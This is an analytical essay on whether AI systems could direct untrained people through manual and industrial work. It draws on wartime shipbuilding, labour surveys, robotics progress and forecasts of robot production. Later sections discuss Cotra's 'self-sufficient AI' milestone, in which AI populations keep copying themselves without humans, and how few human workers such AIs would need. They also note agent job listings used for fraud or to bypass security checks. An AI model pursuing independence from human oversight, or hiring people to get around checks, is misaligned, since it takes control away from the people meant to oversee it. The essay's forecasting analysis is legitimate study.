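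Braverman accepts that the method works and objects to its effect on workers' knowledge. If he is right about the history, an earpiece that supplies one step at a time would leave a worker knowing even less than Taylor's written instructions did. Separating planning from doing also has a practical drawback. Ford describes a Polish workman who spoke no English but indicated, correctly, that the tool in his machine would last longer at a different angle. It had been wearing out after four or five cuts. A directed worker who leaves after a month, or who has learned to do only what the earpiece says, may never make such a suggestion. An AI with good records of tool wear might find the same improvement, but only if it varied the angle.

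### Shipyards that grew tenfold

American shipyards applied these methods to much heavier work during the Second World War. Their workforce grew from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). By June 1943, about 57% of workers in the private yards were classed as craftsmen. That was roughly 780,000 people, eight times the private yards' entire workforce three years earlier, so most of them must have been new to shipbuilding.

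Some workers had learned a trade in other industries, and the title of craftsman also depended on union contracts. On the Pacific coast, where most contracts had a single class of craftsman, nearly half of all workers were first-class craftsmen. On the Atlantic coast, where there were usually at least three classes, only a fifth were. The yards also had about one supervisor for every 13 other workers, so the newcomers had plenty of direction.

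The main product was the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel designed for mass production, with standard structural parts and little inessential equipment. The National Park Service's *Historic Richmond Shipyards* describes how the industrialist Henry Kaiser's engineers at Richmond, California, divided jobs into smaller tasks, trained unskilled workers, and replaced riveting with welding. They began to prefabricate large sections in May 1942, as the yards were recruiting more women, African Americans and people from other states. In February 1943, according to a government history quoted by Kaiser Permanente (2015), women made up 19.4% of Richmond's welders and 37.1% of its boilermakers, but only 11.5% of its shipfitters, who position the steel parts before welding.

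In the nine yards that built at least 100 Liberty ships, the average labour per ship fell by about half, from 1.07 million hours for the first ten ships to 540,000 for the 91st to 100th. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a larger fall of 59% because its starting figure includes slower yards that never built 100 ships. The average time from laying the keel to delivery fell from 205 days for the first ten ships to 59 days for the 41st to 50th.

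The Bureau counts experience among the most important causes, but says it would not have been decisive without other advantages. The fastest yards had open land beside the slipways, where workers could assemble large sections. Some yards had cranes that could lift 80 tons instead of the usual 20, and these yards could build a whole deck house before laying the keel. Welding also removed the need to punch and drill thousands of rivet holes.

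Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, re-examined the case using new data on investment and found that estimates of how fast the yards learned change when they account for capital. He also concluded that the yards achieved part of their measured productivity by sacrificing quality. A congressional subcommittee found that only five of 2,570 Liberty ships had been lost to structural failure, but that count leaves out ships with defects that did not cause their loss.

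The shipyards are therefore strong evidence that an industry can grow tenfold using mostly new people, but weaker evidence that those people needed little skill, since many had months or years to learn. The method also depended on building the same ship repeatedly. When yards switched from Liberty ships to the faster Victory ships, they sometimes had to lay off workers while they prepared for the new design.

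### Training Within Industry

War contractors also needed to train people faster. The War Production Board's *More Production Through Training* explains that the government's Training Within Industry programme borrowed experts from companies to help contractors find enough skilled workers and supervisors. The programme claimed to have responded to an early shortage of 350 lens grinders by cutting their training from sixty months to less than four, according to AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, a blog post about the programme's final report.

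The two figures may describe different jobs. Sixty months could be the time it takes to master all of lens grinding, while four might be enough to learn a few of its operations. In that case, much of the reduction in training time came from dividing the work.

The programme soon settled on standard ten-hour courses for groups of ten, mainly supervisors, beginning with one on how to instruct a new worker. *More Production Through Training* (1940), an Office of Production Management bulletin for experienced workers who had to train a newcomer, starts by reminding them how they felt on their own first day. The instructor could therefore do the job and demonstrate it. An AI could give the same explanations to any number of people at once, but it would have to demonstrate with video.

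Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022) later studied the programme independently in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*. They followed all 11,575 firms that applied and found lasting improvements in their performance and management. A later comment with the same title reproduces the main findings and reports that trained firms' sales rose by 5.3% in the first year, 21.7% at the peak after eight years and 16% after ten. The effects are impressive for such short courses, but they don't measure how quickly novices learned. The gains kept growing long after the wartime recruits had finished their training, so better management probably explains more of them than faster instruction does.

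### Who makes the tools

Ford thought his company had put more skill into planning, management and toolmaking rather than taking skill out of work. His skilled men had stopped building cars, he wrote, and instead worked to "make it easy for others to produce them". Novices directed by AI would likewise depend on skilled people. They would need toolmakers to build the jigs and gauges, setters to adjust each machine before they run it, and mechanics to keep everything working.

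A toolmaker's skill is more useful when a factory makes many copies of a product, because every part made with the tool benefits from it. If a tool costs K and saves s on each part, it pays for itself after K/s parts. A $5,000 fixture that saves $2 a part pays for itself after 2,500 parts, which a car plant might make in a few days and a ship repairer might never make. Ford's company usually adopted an improvement if it paid for itself within about three months. Saving one cent on a part was worth $12,000 a year, so the company could justify spending about $3,000 to achieve it.

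Maintenance is different, because twice as many machines need roughly twice as many repairs. Better design can slow that growth but not stop it.

Redesign also takes time. Ford's camshafts used to come out of the hardening oven warped, and in 1918 the company employed 37 men to straighten them. Several workers experimented for about a year before finding an oven design that prevented the warping. By 1921, the whole operation needed only eight men, although production was much higher.

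Supporters of directed labour can reply that an AI would do the planning and design, leaving a small skilled group to build the first tools. If a fixture takes four weeks to design, eight to make, and four to test and correct, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the wait only from 16 weeks to 12. The AI would save more time across a whole factory, because it could design every fixture at once while human designers worked through them in turn.

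Toolmaking would then be the limit. If a toolmaker can build 25 fixtures a year and each workstation needs two, 1,000 toolmakers can equip 12,500 workstations a year, enough for 37,500 people working in three shifts. AI could raise that number by programming the machines that cut the fixtures. Programming is a large part of the cost of a fixture because a shop often makes only one of each. CloudNC's AI software already shortens this programming for aircraft parts.

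Some of the testing would still have to happen on the factory floor. Ford's company first ran the magneto line at 60 inches a minute, which was too fast, then at 18, which was too slow, and settled on 44. An AI might start with a better guess, but it would still have to find out how quickly the workers on a particular line could work.

The reply is therefore fairly convincing for new factories that mass-produce one product. A small skilled group could prepare work for a much larger unskilled one, as Ford's toolmakers did. But the skilled group has to exist before the first factory opens, and its size limits how many factories can open at once.

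### Work that resists redesign

Repairs to old equipment are the hardest work to simplify. Suppose a plant has 300 different machines, each of which breaks down once every five years. The plant needs about 60 repairs a year, but a special tool for any one machine would be used only once every five years. The machines may also differ from their drawings after decades of modifications. A bolt may have rusted solid, or it may sit behind a pipe where there is room for a hand but not for a jig or a camera. The mechanic has to work on a hidden bolt by touch, and an AI can give little help because it can't see the bolt either.

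A plant can reduce repair work in hard-to-reach places by replacing old machines with ones that have removable modules, but it may have to scrap equipment that still works. It can also cut a larger opening or take a machine to a workshop, if it can afford to stop production for long enough. Otherwise, it needs a skilled mechanic.

Cable work is hard to redesign for a different reason. Cables bend unpredictably and their routes vary between products, so factories still assemble most wiring harnesses (the bundles of cables in cars and aircraft) by hand. But work that is hard to automate can still be easy for a person to learn. A worker can lay numbered wires between pegs on a board that shows the route, and an AI could tell her which wire comes next. Threading a stiff cable through an old ship, past pipes that are not on the plans, is much harder because the worker may have to feel where the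 cable has caught and decide whether pulling will free it or tear the insulation.

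## How much directed labour could produce, and the effect on automation timelines

A novice workforce with good tools and an AI to direct it could probably run many new factories. The resulting increase in physical output is harder to predict. In what they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed labour could raise it about tenfold before robots take over.

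Besides instructing workers through an earpiece, the AI in their version of directed labour would use recordings of the work to improve how whole factories run. It would also coordinate people on large projects, changing the plan as the work progressed. The gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. After that, growth would depend on robots, and people would gradually be left with the tasks at which they had the greatest relative advantage.

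### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The estimate is a product of three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

They base the factor for better workers on studies of how much output varies within a firm. By their reading, one study of mostly manual jobs found that a worker one standard deviation above average produces 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much, or 1.9 times according to a similar study. Only about one worker in 740 is that good, so the factor of 2 assumes that AI direction can bring everybody up to that level. Bringing everybody up to one standard deviation above average, a level that about a sixth of workers already exceed, would give a factor of 1.2 or 1.3.

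This is the only factor that depends directly on guiding people's hands. But the best workers may be stronger, keener or more practised than their colleagues, and an AI can't pass these advantages on through an earpiece. The choice of study also matters a great deal. An appendix to the note cites another study in which a worker three standard deviations up produces 25 times as much as the median worker.

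The factor for better-run firms comes from three papers on how productivity varies between firms. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that an improvement of two standard deviations would multiply a firm's productivity by between 1.7 and 3.7. They don't assume an improvement of three standard deviations because AI can't replace old machines as quickly as it can improve planning. The gain doesn't require novices, since an AI could schedule the work, order the parts and find the bottlenecks in a factory where everybody is skilled.

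No study supports the doubling of the manual workforce, which is a guess about how many people would move into manual work once AI could do their office jobs. Carl Shulman's tenfold figure depends on how much of people's work is hand movement. The two estimates are of different things, so their agreement is not evidence for either.

### Smaller values and overlapping factors

Multiplying the factors also assumes that output rises in proportion to the work people do. In the short run it usually doesn't, because there are only so many machines. Economists often describe this with a production function such as

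Y = A × K^0.4 × (qL)^0.6

where Y is output, K the stock of machines and buildings, L the number of workers, q how good they are and A how well firms are run. The exponents are illustrative. With these values, doubling the number of workers without adding machines raises output by only about half. The table recomputes the total for several sets of factors, with and without this limit.

| Case | Better workers | Better-run firms | More workers | Total | Total with the same machines |
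|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's values | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Highest figures from their main studies | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Lowest figures from their main studies | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| More cautious values | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for factories that stand idle at night, since a second shift can use the same machines. The limit also weakens as industry builds more equipment. But some workers can't produce more however well an AI directs them, because a machine sets their pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) reports, from a survey of American employers, that machinery or software controlled the workload of 19.3% of production workers in 2023. Among people who operate packaging and filling machines, the share was 61.2%.

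The factors also overlap. Well-run firms tend to attract good workers, so part of the gap between firms may come from differences between their workers, which the estimate already counts. If those differences explain a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, the factor for firms falls from 3 to 3^0.75, or about 2.3, and the total falls from 12 to about 9.

The best firms may also employ most of the workers already, in which case comparing them with the average firm overstates the possible gain. Suppose half of all firms produce 1 unit per worker and the other half produce 3. If the better firms employ three-quarters of the workers, average output per worker is 2.5, and bringing every firm up to the best would raise output by 20%. Using the average firm's output per worker, which is 2, would put the gain at 50%.

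Errors in the factors may not cancel out, because if AI is poor at directing people, existing workers improve less and former office workers are less useful. If the newcomers each produce only half as much as existing workers, doubling the workforce raises output by at most 50%.

When Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly AI-run factories could build robots, they consider applying the same sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms. They call that figure "aggressive" because new factories take time to build, and use a gain of two to four times instead. Using that range in the main estimate, which also doubles the workforce, gives a total gain of four to eight times.

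Historical gains have been smaller. The labour needed to build a Liberty ship fell by about half, so productivity roughly doubled from all causes combined. The wartime management courses raised firms' sales by about a fifth at their peak. An AI that watched every workstation might do much better than either, but a three- to sixfold gain over several years is easier to defend than a tenfold one.

Tacit knowledge affects this total less than one might expect. If guiding people's hands made no difference to existing workers, the factor for better workers would fall to 1 and the total from 12 to 6. Reaching 6 would still require the new manual workers to learn their jobs, but they could do so in the ordinary way, as the wartime shipbuilders did.

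### What the tasks require and how long they take to learn

The gain also depends on how much physical production actually needs hands. One way to estimate this is to imagine an economy that makes only what it needs to expand, such as robots, chips, machinery, power and roads. It would need very few waiters or teachers. US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, indicate which occupations would remain. O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation, then allows a breakdown by task, with each task weighted by the number of people who do it:

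- More than half of the tasks would be unnecessary or could be done remotely. The remote ones are mostly routine record-keeping, paperwork and coordination.
- About 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes and trucks.
- About 8% consist of perception, such as reading a gauge or judging whether a part looks right.
- The remaining 33% need movement and manual dexterity.

Factory jobs account for about half of the manual work, outdoor jobs for 32%, and installation, maintenance and repair for 18%. That last group is about 6% of all the tasks, but it includes much of the work that is hardest to simplify.

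If these shares were also shares of working time, and an AI took over everything except the manual third, the same people could do about three times as much manual work. This is well below the tenfold expansion in Shulman's estimate, but more than the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect from office workers. In practice, the gain would be smaller. O*NET counts tasks rather than hours, and a mechanic often looks, thinks and turns the wrench within the same minute, so an AI that took over the thinking would not free her to do manual work elsewhere.

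The breakdown also doesn't show how much skill the manual third requires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how much preparation a worker needs to do a job at a basic level, counting education, credentials, earlier experience and training. In 2024, 46.5% of production workers had jobs that required more than a short demonstration but no more than a month of preparation, compared with 16.4% of installation, maintenance and repair workers. The production figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 59%.

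The Bureau's profiles of the two groups, *Production occupations* and *Installation, maintenance, and repair occupations*, add some detail about their working conditions.

| Share of workers | Production | Installation, maintenance and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Over a short demonstration and up to one month's preparation | 46.5% (2024) | 16.4% (2024) |
| Earlier work experience required | 36.6% (2025) | 59.1% (2024) |
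| On-the-job training required | 89.9% (2025) | 76.4% (2024) |
| Able to pause work | 40.5% (2025) | 70.9% (2024) |
| Supervisor present | 84.9% (2025) | 50.8% (2024) |

A large minority of factory jobs take much longer to learn. According to another release from the Bureau, *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023), 39.3% of production workers and 57.5% of construction workers needed more than a year's preparation in 2022. Very little of the production workers' preparation can be university education, since only 1.5% of them needed a bachelor's degree. The Bureau advises against comparing different editions of the survey, so adding the 2022 and 2024 shares together would be a mistake.

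AI direction can't save much training time in jobs that people already learn within a month. Suppose a worker stays for two years and produces half as much as usual while she is learning. A month of learning reduces her total output by about 2%, and a year reduces it by 25%. Directed labour could therefore save the most in jobs with long training, if that training mainly teaches facts and procedures. The survey does not separate these from manual skill.

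These figures suggest that maintenance is both promising and difficult for AI direction. Most maintenance workers can pause, which suits an AI that needs several seconds to give an instruction. However, the survey question is partly about taking breaks, not about stopping halfway through a weld. More than four in five maintenance workers also need over a month's preparation, and about half have no supervisor nearby to notice when something goes wrong.

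### Three dates for each job

Forecasts of physical automation often run together the dates of three separate developments:

- the direction date, when AI can usefully direct people in a job
- the robot-skill date, when robots can do the same job
- the robot-supply date, when there are enough of those robots to do most of it

Directed labour matters most between the direction date and the robot-supply date. For some jobs that period may never occur, because robots may come first. Robots have welded car bodies on assembly lines for decades, although no AI can yet talk a novice through a weld of that quality. A robot in a fixed cell doesn't need to understand speech or recognise when a beginner is confused. For varied work such as repairs, the direction date probably comes first, because a person already has hands, eyes and common sense.

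Each kind of tacit knowledge affects these dates differently. Relational tacit knowledge, the facts that nobody has written down, can delay both the direction of workers and robot skill, since the AI needs these facts whether it directs a person or controls a machine. An AI that has learned them for one purpose can use them for the other. Collective tacit knowledge, such as what counts as a good enough seam, also matters for both.

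People and robots differ most in somatic tacit knowledge. If a job needs manual skill, production doesn't start immediately at the direction date, because every worker still has to practise. Giving a robot the motor skill may be very hard, but engineers only have to do it once for each type of robot. If learning a movement takes 10,000 hours of practice, a person needs about five working years, while 1,000 robot arms can share the practice and finish in ten hours. Any number of identical arms can then use the result, though arms with different motors or worn joints may need some further adjustment.

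Such parallel practice works best for short movements. A grasp takes a second or two, so a group of robots can attempt it a vast number of times. Practising a day-long repair that could ruin a turbine is much more expensive, even with robots.

The supply date depends on the process knowledge of the factories that make motors, gearboxes, sensors and chips. A perfect robot design would not by itself produce a reliable gearbox factory. Robot production could face the kind of delay TSMC had in Arizona, where it struggled to find people to install equipment, and every new robot plant would need skilled installers at the same time.

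### What AI agents hire people for

AI systems can already pay people to do things in the physical world. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software agents post jobs and pay for them. According to Semafor, one early request offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and an agent helping to run a convention hired somebody to deliver beer when supplies ran low. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* also mentions setting up hardware in offices, which is closer to industrial work.

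For most jobs on the site, though, the employer seems to be a person. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports an October assessment by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, who analysed 779 listings. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent, and 31 as "other". Only about half of the jobs needed someone there in person. One was from a Hungarian artist, who paid $70 for someone to spend two hours in Budapest holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

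YeckehZaare warns that nobody can verify the labels from public data, and they may overstate the number of human employers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from the site's first month. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had arrived through connections meant for software, and all 99 were labelled "human". People can use such connections too, so the share posted by agents is unclear. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some jobs were for fraud or for getting around security checks, and simple filters flagged 17.2% of the listings.

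The supply of workers far exceeds demand. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The 303 listings in the February sample offered 12,049 places and attracted 50,953 applications, or about 168 per listing. Yet only a few hundred places seem to have been filled, mostly for social media campaigns. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads was probably also a count of places rather than listings.

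The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on "tasks anyone can do". They are errands that start with a description and may end with a photograph. An agent that asks someone to collect a parcel doesn't have to explain how to carry it. The marketplace shows that AI systems can find, instruct and pay people, and that many people are willing to take the work. It provides almost no evidence about AI directing skilled work as it happens.

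### Robot hands and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn to use their hands as people do. He argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, with about 17,000 sensors in the skin of the hand, and current robot training methods mostly don't try to reproduce that sense. If Brooks is right, millions of hours of video may not help enough, because it leaves out what the worker feels.

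One reply is that many tasks need less touch than people normally use. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still hold a brimming glass. Some people farm, weld and do construction work with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable. This is fairly strong evidence that a crude gripper can do a great deal if an intelligent system controls it. But prosthesis users have practised for years, often have another hand, and can feel some of the force through the cable and the harness on their shoulders.

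Another reply is that a machine doesn't have to use a tool the way a hand does. A welding torch can be bolted to a robot arm, and an automatic screwdriver can detect a crossed thread from the way the torque rises. The screwdriver measures force at the one place where it matters, so it doesn't need a hand's sense of touch. This approach works best when the factory can bring the work to the machine.

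Recent results in robotics give some support to both sides. In 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had worked at Google's Everyday Robots, published a set of household challenges that he thought were beyond existing systems. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using cameras and simple grippers with no elaborate sense of touch. Holson then set harder challenges, which robots had not completed as of the latest assessments in 2026. A demonstration also shows only that a robot can do a task at least once, and factory managers need to know how often it fails.

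When a person controls a robot remotely, we can see what its body can do independently of its software. An operator wearing a virtual reality headset has used 1X's NEO humanoid to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry, so its body can do these tasks, though slowly, even if its software can't do them alone. Such demonstrations rarely include digging, power tools or other forceful work, so we can learn little from them about construction.

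Soft objects and objects hidden from view are still hard for robots to handle. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires of a car's wiring harness, but none can lay out a whole harness. Connecting a plug behind a flange or turning a bolt inside a cabinet is hard because the robot has to work by feel, and most grippers have very little sense of touch.

Brooks's argument is therefore strongest for repairs to equipment designed for human hands. A directed worker has an advantage over a robot here because she can feel a bolt and describe it to the AI. But these repairs also take the longest to learn and are the hardest to supervise through a camera. The last jobs to be automated may need experienced mechanics more than novices with headsets.

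### Building enough robots

A robot that can do a job makes little difference to the economy until factories have produced a great many copies. Davidson and Hadshar report that the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. They think the first robots able to build more robots could double much faster. One of their calculations starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, because it is more productive and never stops for the night. It would earn back its cost in

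100,000 / (6 × 40,000) ≈ 0.42 years

or five months. The price of one robot, however, doesn't include the cost of building new factories in a hurry. After allowing for that and for cheaper AI labour, they arrive at about a year or less.

Their other method compares the value American manufacturing adds each year with the value of its buildings and equipment. There is about $5.40 of physical capital for every $2.60 of annual output, so the capital would take about two years to reproduce itself, or less if AI made it more productive. In their appendix, they nevertheless conclude that the initial doubling time is probably "on the order of a few years", which is longer than the one year they give in the main text.

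The difference between a one-year and a two-year doubling time matters because the starting number is so small. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025. Reaching 100 million takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if each took one year and twenty if each took two. But production usually gets cheaper with experience. If the first three doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, all ten take a little over five years.

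Manufacturers could also start by converting car factories to make humanoid robots, instead of waiting for robots to build new factories. They are still far from large-scale production. Unitree, a Chinese company, shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and Figure and 1X have opened factories that can each make about 10,000 a year.

### Whether directed labour speeds up automation

Directed workers could help to build the robots that replace them. They could assemble motors, wire control cabinets and put up factories before robots were able to do so. Suppose they multiply the capacity to make robots by g before robots start to reproduce themselves, and each doubling after that takes d years. The robot-supply date then comes earlier by

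d × log₂(g)

years. With a doubling time of one year, a tenfold gain saves 3.3 years and a twofold gain saves one. The large disagreement over how much directed labour could produce is therefore worth only about two years on the supply date. If each doubling takes two years, it is worth more than four.

Directed workers would also produce training data. A million of them wearing cameras would record about two billion hours a year, twice the largest collection that robotics laboratories are expected to buy over the next few years. The recordings would be more useful than ordinary factory footage, because each would include the AI's instruction, what the worker did and whether it succeeded. Novices' mistakes would be useful too, since robots have to learn to recover from their own. But the cameras wouldn't record how much force workers apply, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't copy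 everything a hand does.

Directed labour might also help automation if factories redesign their work to suit novices. A funnel-shaped socket or a pump that comes out as a single module makes the job easier for both a novice and a robot with limited dexterity, so a factory that has made such changes for directed workers has already done part of the engineering for automation.

Cheap directed labour can also delay the adoption of robots, however. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own, program and maintain, and does the work of one person. It costs less than a skilled worker who earns $80,000, but more than a directed worker who does the same job for $30,000. The employer will wait until the robot's annual cost falls by 40%. Davidson and Hadshar cite Goldman Sachs estimates that robot costs recently fell by 40% in a year, although the bank had earlier expected 15% to 20%. The employer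 waits one year if costs fall at the faster rate, and about three years if they fall by 15% a year. Such a delay can last a long time. Wiring harnesses, for example, are still assembled by hand partly because labour is cheap.

The strength of this effect depends on how many people want the work. If AI takes over office jobs and physical industry grows slowly, many people may compete for manual jobs and keep wages low. If industry grows as fast as Davidson and Hadshar imagine, it will run short of workers, and employers will want robots even when directed workers are cheaper per hour. Davidson and Hadshar note that wages for physical labour could rise during this stage, but they are unsure because the supply of workers would also rise.

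Directed labour would most likely bring automation forward at robot factories and their suppliers, which would have strong reasons to automate quickly because each robot they make can help to make more. It would be more likely to postpone automation in small trades where each product is different, a robot needs a lot of programming, and a few cheap workers can meet the whole demand.

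## How many people an AI population would still need

AI systems may be unable to run without something made by a small trade that stays manual because a few low-paid workers can meet the whole demand. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people still mine the materials, build the equipment and repair it. Automation should reduce the number of people involved. What AI systems could do without human cooperation depends on how many people are still needed and how much training they require.

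### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026) set out her idea of self-sufficient AI in a newsletter post because she thought "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague a term to forecast. Her test is whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The AI systems would need constant repair work just to keep running. They could at first multiply by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects that they would eventually run out of such efficiency gains and have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. Over longer periods, they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

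The test depends on both what AI systems already run and what they could run. If people still operate the power stations when they die, the electricity may fail before an AI has robots in place, even if it understands turbines well. Cotra sees this as a strength of the definition, because forecasters who use it have to say how quickly they expect industry to adopt the technology. She also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the chain and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

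### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross on the way to full automation. The sector's output is Y(H, A) with both humans and AIs, Y(0, A) with only AIs, and Y(H, 0) with only humans.

- Adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0. The AIs and their machines can produce something unaided, even if very little.
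- Parity: Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0). Losing the AIs would now cost more output than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A). Removing the humans would raise output.

Farming has not reached even the first threshold. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall to zero without people, because the machines would stand idle. Chess is well past the last threshold, since a human partner only slows a chess computer down.

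The most important sector here is what she calls AI production, the whole chain of chips, factories, equipment makers and power plants behind AI systems. She expects AI research to cross the three thresholds first. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, so progress in AI production would then depend mainly on having enough robots and on companies using AI in enough places.

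Adequacy in AI production is not quite the same as self-sufficiency, because unaided output could be too low to replace what wears out. A blog post from AI Impacts, a research group, puts the working life of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the main type of AI chip, at about five to seven years. Suppose the AI population runs on 10 million such chips, and the factories can make 100,000 a year with no people left. If a chip lasts six years, the number in use would shrink towards

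100,000 × 6 = 600,000

or 6% of the original population. Even that assumes that the factories and power stations don't wear out faster than robots can repair them. The population would survive only if output held up, and it would need growing output to keep multiplying.

### Two quantities for a weaker milestone

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suggests that weaker milestones would be more useful for policy. These would be based on how many people it takes to sustain a given AI population, and whether those people need expertise or could just follow an AI's directions.

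Let N(t) be the smallest number of people who could keep the AI population from shrinking if none of them had more than t years of training in the job. A plan that relies on directed workers needs about N(0) people. Allowing more training can't raise this number, because trained people can do everything that untrained people can.

Under this definition, N(0) may not exist, which a plain headcount would not show. If one essential job requires four years of practice, no number of untrained people would be enough, because even a billion of them would have to wait four years for the first one to learn it.

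The number of people needed also depends on how many AIs they have to sustain and how many robots help them. In her debate with Lee, Cotra first asked about a thousand workers directed by AIs. When he objected, she explained that she was picturing thousands of people alongside millions of robots. The people would do the leftover jobs, much as someone in an almost fully automated factory still picks things up and puts them down.

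### Ten years or fifty

In Cotra and Lee, Cotra gives full AI self-sufficiency a better than even chance of arriving within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's intuition comes from writing about robots that took longer than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held the robots back. His other example is Waymo's self-driving cars. Ten years ago their software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and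 nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

Both examples come from public streets, where a robot has to cope with whatever it meets. The owner of a chip factory can alter the building to suit the robot and has far more to gain from doing so. Cotra argues for similar reasons that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology worked. The argument is more convincing for chip factories and data centres than for the mines and power lines that supply them, where robots would face conditions as untidy as those on the street.

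Cotra and Lee disagree less about how fast robot production could grow than their dates suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. If factories make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year, the total passes 2.5 million after eight years, 100 million after about 13, and a billion after about 17. The first figure fits Cotra's ten-year forecast, and the other two fit Lee's range. They disagree about how many robots the AI population would need and whether Lee's 10 to 20 years have already begun. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids have adequate bodies and poor software. Lee thinks their bodies are too clumsy, have too little battery life and are too expensive to repair.

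Cotra also considers a second route that needs few or no robots. Very capable AI systems might direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks such a new technology could take decades.

They do agree that directed workers could sustain an AI-run society before robots could do so alone. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Such a society could exist once the direction date had passed for every essential job, but full self-sufficiency would also require the robot-supply dates to have passed.

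### The last 1% of the work

Cotra suggested that an AI population would need a thousand people, and Lee first answered that it would need tens of millions. When she added millions of robots to the scenario, he still rejected a figure in the thousands, but said he didn't know whether the number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

He argues that the jobs left for people would be so scattered that the workers could not all live in one place. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1%. Other people would have to climb telephone poles to replace cables, or crawl under buildings to connect them.

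Suppose 100,000 sites each need a person for 1% of an eight-hour shift, or about five minutes a day. That adds up to 8,000 hours, a full day's work for 1,000 people. But if every site needs somebody close by, it takes 100,000 people, most of whom spend the day waiting. If one person can cover ten sites by driving between them, it takes 10,000. The number of people needed for the same amount of work can therefore match Cotra's figure or be a hundred times as high, depending on how far apart the jobs are and how long they can wait. A mine with a month's ore in storage can rely on a travelling crew, but a data centre needs someone nearby in case its cooling system fails.

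The robots' reliability matters just as much. If a million robots each break down once a week and each repair takes an hour, repairs alone would take about 18,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If each robot breaks down once a year, repairs would take about 340 people. Cotra's figure of thousands is plausible only if the robots are fairly reliable or can repair one another.

Lee also doubts small numbers because, if a thousand humanoid bodies were enough to do the remaining work, an AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. Poor robots could then soon take the place of the last thousand people, so that milestone would last only briefly. This wouldn't apply to work that such robots can't do at all, such as freeing a hidden bolt by touch. The last thousand people might be doing mostly that kind of work, which would make them unusually hard to replace.

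Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Lee mentions the many products and inputs of a modern civilisation, while Cotra is thinking of the supply chain that produces AI. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, about the same as Lee's first figure for a society that AI runs. Every headcount also doubles if half of the people work at feeding, housing and caring for the whole group.

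### Ten thousand directed workers and 500 specialists

Consider an invented case in which an AI population, with plenty of robots, depends on 10,000 directed workers and 500 specialists in 40 trades. The average trade has 12 or 13 people, but the sizes vary a good deal. These are four of the trades:

| Trade | Specialists | Time to train a replacement | If one specialist leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
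| High-voltage electricians | 60 | 4 years | The others absorb the work |
| Pressure-pipe welders | 25 | 2 years | The others absorb the work |
| Vacuum-pump rebuilders | 3 | 4 years | Spares run out after 1.5 years |
| Mirror polishers | 2 | 6 years | Spares last 8 years |

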